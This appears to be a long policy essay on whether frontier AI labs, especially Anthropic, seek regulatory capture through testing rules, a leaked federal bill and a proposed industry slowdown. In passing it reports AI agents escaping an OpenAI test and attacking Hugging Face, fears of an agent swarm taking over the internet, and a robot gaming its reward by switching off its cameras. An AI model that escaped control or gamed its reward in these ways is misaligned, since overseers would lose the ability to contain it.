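- Coxon had received a scholarship from Good Ventures in 2022.
- In a sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted him, 76% were foreign.

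Wilcox adds that a communications firm, DEY, was seeking interviews for Coxon the next day and had also worked with well-known people who warn of AI catastrophe.

The newspaper story shows that somebody planned the announcement, and if Wilcox is right about DEY, Coxon had professional help with publicity. People who want attention for a warning often arrange both. The other points are weaker. Tallinn funds many safety groups, and their leaders would likely repost a warning they agreed with. The scholarship came before Coxon worked at either lab. Most X users live outside the United States, so a mostly foreign audience isn't suspicious for a post with more than 100 million views.

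None of this shows that Anthropic or its investors asked Coxon to resign or told him what to write. In his post, he accused Anthropic by name and suggested a temporary ban on some kinds of AI progress, while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic may have benefited when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a federal AI agency a few days later, but that doesn't make it responsible for the post. It is quite possible that safety advocates helped Coxon with publicity without Anthropic's involvement.

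### Groups that the companies fund

Critics of the safety groups rarely look as closely at organisations on the other side. Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance in 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator backed the American Innovators Network, which opposes state AI bills. In 2025 OpenAI set up a $50 million fund for nonprofits and community groups while it was seeking officials' approval to restructure its business.

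| Source of money | Recipient | Funder's interest | Recipient's role in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Tuna | RAND | Their foundation holds Anthropic shares | Helped shape Biden's AI order |
| Tallinn | METR | Invested in Anthropic | Tests models and publishes the results |
| Meta and IBM | AI Alliance | Both release open-weight models | Sought exceptions to SB 1047 and opposed RAISE |
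| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | American Innovators Network | Both invest in AI start-ups | Opposes state AI bills |
| OpenAI | Nonprofits and community groups | Needed approval to restructure | No known role in AI bills for most of them |

The AI Alliance and the American Innovators Network have closer ties to business interests than RAND or METR do. Their backers are companies and investors with a direct stake in the bills, and both groups ask for much the same things as their backers. That isn't proof of capture either. Legislators did weaken RAISE before it became law, but the governor, several companies and their trade associations all wanted changes, so nobody can say how much of the weakening was due to either group. The two groups' members may also sincerely believe that the bills would harm open research.

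OpenAI has suspected its critics of working for a competitor. In 2025 it used Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, NBC News reported. They included the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, and Encode, which was co-sponsoring SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, as well as information about Musk.

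Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk's side and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding it. Encode said Musk was not funding it. It was fair to ask about funding in a lawsuit, and Musk had been a major donor to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. The request for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify, because the bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's restructuring.

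Some people at OpenAI were uncomfortable with the tactic. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that it "doesn't seem great". A small nonprofit can spend a large part of its budget answering a subpoena, so OpenAI's subpoenas could discourage criticism even if it sent them only to defend itself in court. They didn't stop SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, less than two weeks before Calvin described his subpoena publicly.

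## Would mandatory testing of new models protect the largest labs?

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it let a developer release a model without asking permission. In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed mandatory tests, which he compared to the testing of aircraft. His proposal is the closest Anthropic has come to asking for the licensing that critics feared in 2023, so its details matter more to the capture accusation than anything the company said about SB 53.

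### From disclosure to aviation rules

Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a law written in 2023 or 2024, before anyone knew how best to test for the risks, might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had since proved that the cyber risks were real, and that biological risks might soon follow.

Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency, like the Federal Aviation Administration, or a private body authorised and inspected by the government, similar to Dean Ball's scheme. The government could block a model only over those four risks, and the law would need protections against political favouritism. Axios'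 *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* noted that the proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

The details, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay in its Advanced AI Framework, are looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline can't carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a developer wouldn't have to wait for approval to release a model. It would publish its test results at release, publish a risk report every six months, and regularly have an independent evaluator review that report.

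Anthropic offered several options for stopping a dangerous model. An agency could fine the developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Lawmakers could also require the agency to go to court for any of these. Anthropic said lawmakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and revisit the choice later.

### The plans from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

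In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared Amodei's plan with proposals from Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman. Hassabis wanted a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokerages fund and a federal agency oversees. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, but passing a review could later become a condition of sale. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States and modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to enforce compliance.

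Hassabis's plan starts more gently than Amodei's but might do more to keep out competitors. If the reviews became compulsory, an organisation funded by the incumbents would help decide whether their rivals could sell anything. A new brokerage needs FINRA's approval before it opens, and FINRA's rules give it about six months to decide. In the worked example, a six-month wait made the licence expensive for the newcomer. Federal oversight could prevent some abuses, though the overseers would depend on that organisation for much of their information.

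Axios pointed out that the three labs already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification requires, while start-ups and open-source developers would find certification much harder. Jack Clark of Anthropic called Hassabis's plan "excellent", and Altman and Elon Musk praised it too. These rivals might agree because they all expect to gain from a barrier to entry, or because they are all worried about the same risks.

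OpenAI also published a blueprint for federal rules, eight days before Anthropic's framework. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI had described the preemption of state rules in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the organisations that would assess models. If Congress passed the plan in that form, state rules could disappear well before anyone had built the federal tests meant to replace them.

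### A "DMV for AI"

The August dispute began when the investor Gavin Baker said on the All-In Podcast that people he trusted had told him Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Baker's claim was second-hand, so it is poor evidence of what Amodei wants.

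David Sacks, who co-hosts the podcast, repeated his charge of regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker in a post on X, writing that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He pointed to exemptions based on revenue, training costs and how advanced a model is. He also said he wanted rules that left room for open-weight models.

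Sacks then compared an AI regulator to the Department of Motor Vehicles, where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would wait in "long queues" for approval, and that China wouldn't impose the same delay on its own developers.

Kahn sided with Amodei on regulation, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a frontier lab costs far more to open than a restaurant. A rule that deterred two frontier developers might also matter a great deal, unlike one that deterred two restaurants.

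Anthropic's framework supports Amodei's answer as far as small companies are concerned. It covers a developer only if it trains a model using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue that spent $280 million on a training run would not be covered unless its total AI research and development spending for the year exceeded $1 billion. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue.

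His answer is less convincing for well-funded challengers. The spending test could cover a company that had nothing to sell yet, and few companies can compete with the leading labs on less than $1 billion a year. SB 53 would exempt that company from most duties until its revenue passed $500 million. Anthropic's 2026 framework therefore covers more of its potential rivals than SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed in 2025.

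The cost would still be modest. If evaluations and extra security cost $20 million a year, that would be 2% of the $1 billion research budget at which the duties begin. Anthropic would have to pay for them too, while competitors below that threshold would be exempt and so have an advantage until they reached it.

A queue like the one Sacks describes could form even though the framework doesn't include one. Under one of the options, an agency could forbid a developer from releasing more models if its evaluation was missing or its evaluator wasn't qualified. Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". A newcomer that couldn't find a qualified evaluator might have to wait, while an established lab could keep selling its older models.

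The framework also asks developers to watch for distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on the output of another company's model without permission, and to share what they find with the government and each other. This could protect closed labs from lower-cost imitators, including some open-weight developers. It may also improve security, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. This part of the framework fits Sacks's theory best, though it asks for monitoring and reporting, not a ban on open models.

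### The leaked bill

On 16 October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) treated the draft as unverified and noted that none of its 37 pages mentions Anthropic. But a spokesperson had already told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank.

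The federal proposal defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. It has two tiers of developer and a $500 million revenue test. The biggest labs would have to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay outside evaluators to check their models every 180 days. The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. They could take money from the labs they evaluated as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

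To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court in Washington, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

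Nobody would write detailed standards under the bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reported that evaluators could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could not set standards for them or define a safe model. States could no longer write their own rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, though they would keep their laws on subjects such as child safety.

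Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July. The table's information on that bill comes from the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Leaked draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ |
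| Financial test | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI research | For audits, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years; for outside verification, over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | $500 million in revenue |
| Who can stop a model | An agency, possibly only through a court | Commerce Department, for 45 days and then 90 | A court, if the Commerce Department asks |
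| Grounds | "Significant" catastrophic risk, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from one of three causes |
| Evaluators | Licensing is an option | The government licenses them | They certify themselves |
| State laws | Override only if federal law is at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | Similar, and states couldn't suspend models |

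### Too weak or too strict?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the draft in a post on his blog, thezvi, titled *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said it gave up important state laws in exchange for some transparency and little enforcement, and concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put business interests and political self-protection ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other labs had offered, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns.

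Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, was angriest that the draft would stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. Judges would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. They would have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't require them to consider the harm of not suspending the model. Calvin thought the bill would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

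That is plausible, though nobody knows how far state courts would go under existing law. Eight states suing OpenAI have already asked for a halt to its testing of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, thezvi reported. The draft might have prevented a court from granting such a request.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) complained that the government couldn't regulate a model that might kill only a few people. This is an overstatement, because the threshold limits the power to suspend a model, not the developer's other duties or its liability in court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) observed that none of the incidents labs had recently disclosed had caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. But the test is the risk of such harm, so the government wouldn't have to wait for it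 to happen.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted by thezvi. He said the draft turned the framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, since the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

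Cimino also said that the risk threshold came straight from California law. SB 53 uses the same numbers to define the risks that a developer has to plan for and report on, whereas the draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. Adding the word "imminent" makes the limit tighter, because a company can plan for a danger years before it becomes imminent. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the threshold.

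His defence of preemption is harder to reconcile with the framework, in which Anthropic said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless federal law met or exceeded "the strongest measures" it proposed. The draft left out licensing for evaluators and replaced a "significant" risk with an imminent one, so it didn't meet Anthropic's condition. Cimino called the wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). By 30 November Amodei was asking for testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, and for federal rules that states could exceed (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

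Sacks and Mowshowitz both accuse Anthropic of putting its own interests first, but they describe opposite kinds of capture. Sacks alleges that testing would become so slow and expensive that only the largest labs could cope, while Mowshowitz alleges that a weak federal law would replace stronger state ones. The draft fits Mowshowitz's accusation much better, because self-certified evaluators would be cheap, no developer would need approval before a release, and the government would find it hard to suspend anyone's model. A lab trying to keep competitors out would benefit more from expensive licensed evaluators and a powerful agency.

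A few details still support Sacks's view. Under the lower compute threshold, a start-up that spent $17 million on a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations would count as a frontier developer, which it doesn't under current American laws. The start-up's duties would be light, though, if the draft's lower tier resembles California's.

Even the charge of weakening capture is only partly proven. Carpenter and Moss's conditions require an actual change in policy, and Anthropic hasn't achieved one with the draft because Congress hasn't passed it. The draft also adds provisions that SB 53 lacks, including regular outside evaluations and a court's power to halt a lab's internal use of a model. Whether the public would lose overall depends on how useful these provisions would be without standards for the evaluators.

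The changes that safety advocates want would also make Sacks's concern more realistic. Licensing could leave newcomers with fewer evaluators to choose from, and an agency that can write rules and suspend models can favour one company over another. These risks make the details of a stronger bill important, but they aren't a good reason to keep the bill weak.

### Details that would decide the effect

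Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework is consistently easier on challengers. Suppose a start-up spends $350 million a year on AI for three years, earns $20 million a year, and trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly audit, because the start-up's three-year spending exceeds $1 billion and its revenue exceeds $50 million. Anthropic's framework would exempt it. But a company with $600 million in AI revenue would need an independent evaluator under Anthropic's framework, while the FRONTIER Act wouldn't require a licensed verifier until the company was far larger.

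The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. This would protect small developers, but it would be a problem if dangerous models became cheap to train. Anthropic suggests that lawmakers might eventually use a threshold based on capabilities, which would cover cheap but dangerous models and might also cover companies that the current thresholds leave out.

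Time limits matter most if lawmakers require approval before release, which none of the three texts appears to do. Even a temporary order could still hurt a start-up, since a 45-day suspension would cost a company that spends $10 million a month about $15 million. If Congress did require approval, it could set a deadline and let the developer release the model if the reviewer missed it. That would prevent indefinite delays, but it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because the reviewer was short of staff. Giving reviewers enough money to finish on time would be safer.

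Who appoints and pays evaluators affects both kinds of capture. Bullock warned that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer labs the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers, but the largest developers would still hire their own. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the government should approve private assessors and always keep the authority to act when they fail.

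Anthropic's framework includes a better option than its draft bill did. An agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to labs at random, and the industry could pay them through a common fund. A lab then couldn't shop for a lenient evaluator, and a newcomer wouldn't have to compete with Anthropic to hire a good one. If contributions rose with revenue, the newcomer would also pay very little. Cimino said Anthropic was still considering how to stop labs from shopping for lenient evaluators.

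Open-weight models would need their own rules, but the framework's duties for developers don't mention these models. Officials couldn't usefully restrict an open model after its release, so they might examine it more strictly than a closed one beforehand. The FRONTIER Act lists publishing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment and report. This burdens open-weight developers but still allows open releases, whereas requiring developers to keep control of every copy would ban them in practice.

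Congress could also add a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Neither Anthropic's framework nor the official summary of the FRONTIER Act includes one. If the testing duties expired but the ban on state rules remained, developers would have fewer obligations than they do now. If the ban expired first, states could act when federal rules became outdated, and labs that wanted a single national standard would have a reason to help Congress update it.

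Trahan has since proposed another answer to preemption. Her November summary of the bill calls for a federal minimum that would leave more protective state laws in force (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The idea has a better chance now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). It would make it harder to weaken regulation through capture, but developers would have to keep track of different state rules. Large labs can afford that more easily than start-ups, so the exemptions for smaller companies would matter even more.

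## Would an agreed slowdown be a cartel?

The testing rules that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would let labs develop new models as fast as they liked, as long as they tested them. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for competing companies to slow down together, which was a more unusual request. Companies that agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law, so critics could now also accuse the labs of wanting the government's help to form a cartel.

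### The essay and Sacks's reply

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), which he thought could outpace people's ability to understand and control them. The second was an incident in July, when about 1,200 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and hundreds of them attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

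His plan had three steps. First, labs would let independent evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Amodei called some forms of the second step "legally challenging" and suggested in a footnote that government could mediate or could waive antitrust restrictions. The American Conservative quotes him as wanting a "narrow waiver" for "certain kinds of safety conversations". He thought regulation would work better than voluntary coordination because it would also cover labs that didn't want to cooperate.

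Amodei helped his accusers when he wrote in the essay that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A cartel offers its members much the same thing, but so does any safety rule that applies equally to competitors.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026). David Sacks replied on X the next day, in a post that Townhall (2026) reproduced. He told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead", saying that their companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that fear of lawsuits already gave them a selfish reason to do so. He told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", or that evaluators had to police competitors who weren't at the frontier. If they didn't simply slow down,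 he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks was right to ask for conduct that would require some sacrifice from the labs. But a lab that believes its own warnings might still refuse to slow down alone, because a less careful competitor could take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described this problem in July. All the labs might prefer everyone to slow down, but each does best if it keeps racing while the others slow. Sacks thought the two leaders could solve this between themselves, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But such an agreement creates the antitrust problem.

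### What competitors may agree to do

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. But they automatically condemn some kinds, including price-fixing and limits on output.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court might treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because the labs would be agreeing not to develop and release products. A safety justification might not save the agreement even under the rule of reason, since the Supreme Court in 1978 rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Sacks was correct that a lab that slows down alone doesn't break section 1, which requires an agreement. But the commitments, verification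 and penalties for cheating that would make a joint pause work would also help to prove that an illegal agreement existed.

The government has treated an agreement to slow innovation as a restraint of trade before. In 1969 American carmakers settled a Justice Department lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. They had allegedly delayed a technology that would protect the public, whereas the labs say a slowdown would protect the public. That difference matters when judging the policy, but it might not persuade a court.

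The labs could seek protection in three ways:

- They could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.
- They could register a joint research venture under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts would then apply the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs could recover only their actual losses instead of three times as much. But the law generally doesn't cover agreements to restrict members' separate research, which is what a slowdown would do.
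- They could ask Congress for an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed one for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. It wouldn't obviously cover an agreement about the pace of development.

The labs have much more freedom to lobby for a law that slows everyone down. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, competitors may jointly petition the government for a law even if they want it to hurt their rivals. In the first case, railroads had run a deceptive publicity campaign against truckers, and Pennsylvania's governor had vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks. The court still ruled for the railroads. The labs' lobbying for a slowdown could therefore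 be legal even if Sacks was right about their motives.

The doctrine probably wouldn't protect labs that agreed to slow down while they waited for Congress. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to protect lawyers who had jointly turned away new cases until the local government raised their fees.

Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would be the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Labs therefore have an innocent reason to ask for rules that also apply to their rivals. A lab that wanted a cartel might make the same request, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive.

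Antitrust officials have been sceptical about a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate safety work didn't need an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet any lab with a concern. Mondaq adds that sharing a software vulnerability carries much less legal risk than discussing when to release a model.

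OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that the talks didn't need a waiver. Three days later, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as acceptance. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs will still have to prove that the companies made an agreement, and executives can praise the same essay without making one.

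### Who gains from a waiting period?

An ordinary cartel makes less of a product to raise the price. An agreed slowdown would limit improvements, and the labs could keep selling as much access to their existing models as customers wanted. They might still charge more than they could if better models kept arriving, but their clearest gain would be lower spending. If a lab trains a $1 billion model every six months, adding two months to the cycle cuts its yearly training costs from $2 billion to $1.5 billion.

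The American Conservative similarly argues that unprofitable labs could reduce investment without fear that "hungrier competitors" would overtake them. It also compares inspections inside the labs to the published rates that helped railroad cartels catch members who secretly cut prices. The comparison is fair about enforcement, but a sincere safety agreement would need inspections too.

The saving is much less attractive if competitors don't slow down. In November Amodei suggested that a lab should have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Suppose that the followers are about four months, or 120 days, behind, which is Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models, and that each wait delays a lab's next model by its full length:

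| Leaders' remaining advantage | Only the leaders wait | Everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| After one 60-day wait | 60 days | 120 days |
| After two 60-day waits | None | 120 days |
| After one 90-day wait | 30 days | 120 days |
| After two 90-day waits | None | 120 days |

If only the leaders wait, the followers gain most, because they catch up within two generations. If everyone waits, the leaders keep their advantage and spend less, while the followers lose a chance to overtake them. Customers wait longer for better models in both cases, though the public may benefit if the labs use the time to make those models safer.

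The left-hand column probably exaggerates the leaders' loss. The leaders could continue their research with older models during each 60-day wait. If only a quarter of each wait became a real delay, their advantage would last eight generations. Followers that learn from the leaders' models would slow down too, and a follower that caught up would be at the frontier and have to start waiting as well.

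The wait would be a weaker barrier to newcomers than the six-month licence in the worked example, because a start-up could sell its new model while it waited. The wait would still slow the start-up's work on its next model.

Congress can't make Chinese developers wait. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. At the lower end of that range, two 90-day waits could use up the entire lead. He also wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and act more strongly against distillation, InfoCom reports. These measures would hold back competitors that an American waiting period couldn't reach, so they fit the cartel theory better than the waiting period does. But someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would also worry about Chinese labs catching up.

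### What Amodei proposed in November

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He set out five principles for legislation covering companies whose models are at or near the frontier, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026):

1. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
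2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit models, and officials could block any that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would have access similar to employees'.
4. Developers would observe the 60-to-90-day wait, which an agency could extend.
5. Officials could block the training or use of models that reached certain levels of ability without matching safety and security.

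The fifth principle would give officials much more power than the leaked October draft of Anthropic's bill, which would let a court suspend a model only if the risk was imminent. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, says officials could act even without an imminent risk. This power is close to licensing, so the capture accusation is more plausible for the principle than for the draft.

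Who would have to wait depends on what "near the frontier" means. Amodei wrote that the rules Anthropic supports apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Hot Air objects that the October draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, about 1% of what it says the leading models now use. The draft had lighter duties for smaller developers, and nobody has tied the waiting period to that threshold. If Congress did, many followers would have to wait along with the leaders, and the right-hand column of the table would be the better guide.

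According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also said that a company that obeyed the new rules should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. This contradicts Sacks's claim that the labs wanted an approval process to replace product liability. It is also evidence against a purely selfish motive, since protection from lawsuits would be worth a great deal to Anthropic.

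### Did Anthropic slow down without permission?

Anthropic did part of what Sacks had asked. It postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it can use the model for safety work but won't use it for research on making later models more capable.

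The delay may be damaging, because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). These releases also weaken Sacks's claim that two companies alone could set the pace.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay shows much restraint. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough. Its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus could bring legal trouble. But the company released its most powerful models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

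The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy them that day, so investors weren't necessarily rewarding the delay.

A six-week delay is also small compared with Anthropic's speedup. METR estimated, WPXI reports, that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would produce about as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

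Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait it wants the law to require. It seems willing to accept a short delay alone, but a longer one only if its competitors do too. A lab worried about a race would behave this way, but a lab that wanted to protect its lead might do the same. Still, Sacks had warned against demanding regulation in exchange for slowing down, and Anthropic didn't make its delay conditional on legislation.

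Other critics object to who would be in charge. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained that Amodei had said nothing about controlling the officials who could shut models down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

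Amodei responds to the suggestion that labs slow down voluntarily by saying that one company breaking its promises could endanger everyone. He has promised to delay training again if Anthropic's safeguards aren't good enough by January. A second delay would hurt Anthropic more than the first, especially if Google and OpenAI kept going.

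## Do the labs believe their own warnings, and does it matter?

One act rarely settles what someone believes. Anthropic's admirers can cite its six-week training delay as proof that Dario Amodei means what he says, and its critics can call the delay cheap publicity. But the heads of the labs have talked about these dangers for more than ten years, so we can compare their early statements with what they did once caution became expensive.

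### Before there was anything to sell

In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". OpenAI was founded that December and first sold access to a model in 2020, so he wasn't protecting a product. But he may have been looking for backers, since Elon Musk, who shared the fear, became one of OpenAI's first donors.

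Altman sounded calmer about the risk of extinction as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, months after signing the extinction statement, he said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay on the future of AI didn't mention the possibility. This counts against the idea that he invented the danger to keep out competitors, because he had far more to protect by then than in 2015. But he may also say whatever suits his company at the time, and optimism appeals to investors.

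Amodei's early record is more technical. In 2016, when he worked at Google, he and five co-authors published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", about how AI systems could cause accidents. In one example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its cameras. The paper shows that he took loss of control seriously five years before he co-founded Anthropic, but it avoids extreme scenarios, so it doesn't show that he expected extinction.

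### Choices that cost money

Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The best early example is Claude itself, which the company had working by the summer of 2022 but held back. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the market. Holding Claude back turned out to be very expensive, though nobody knew then how much a chatbot would be worth.

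Anthropic also lost business in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused to lift its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Emarat Al Youm's *أنثروبيك" تحذر المستثمرين من استهداف إدارة ترامب لها* (2026). In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, so the direct loss was small. The larger danger was that military contractors would leave too. The dispute suggests that Anthropic will accept losing business over a principle, but it was about how people use AI, so it is little evidence of whether the company fears losing control of AI.

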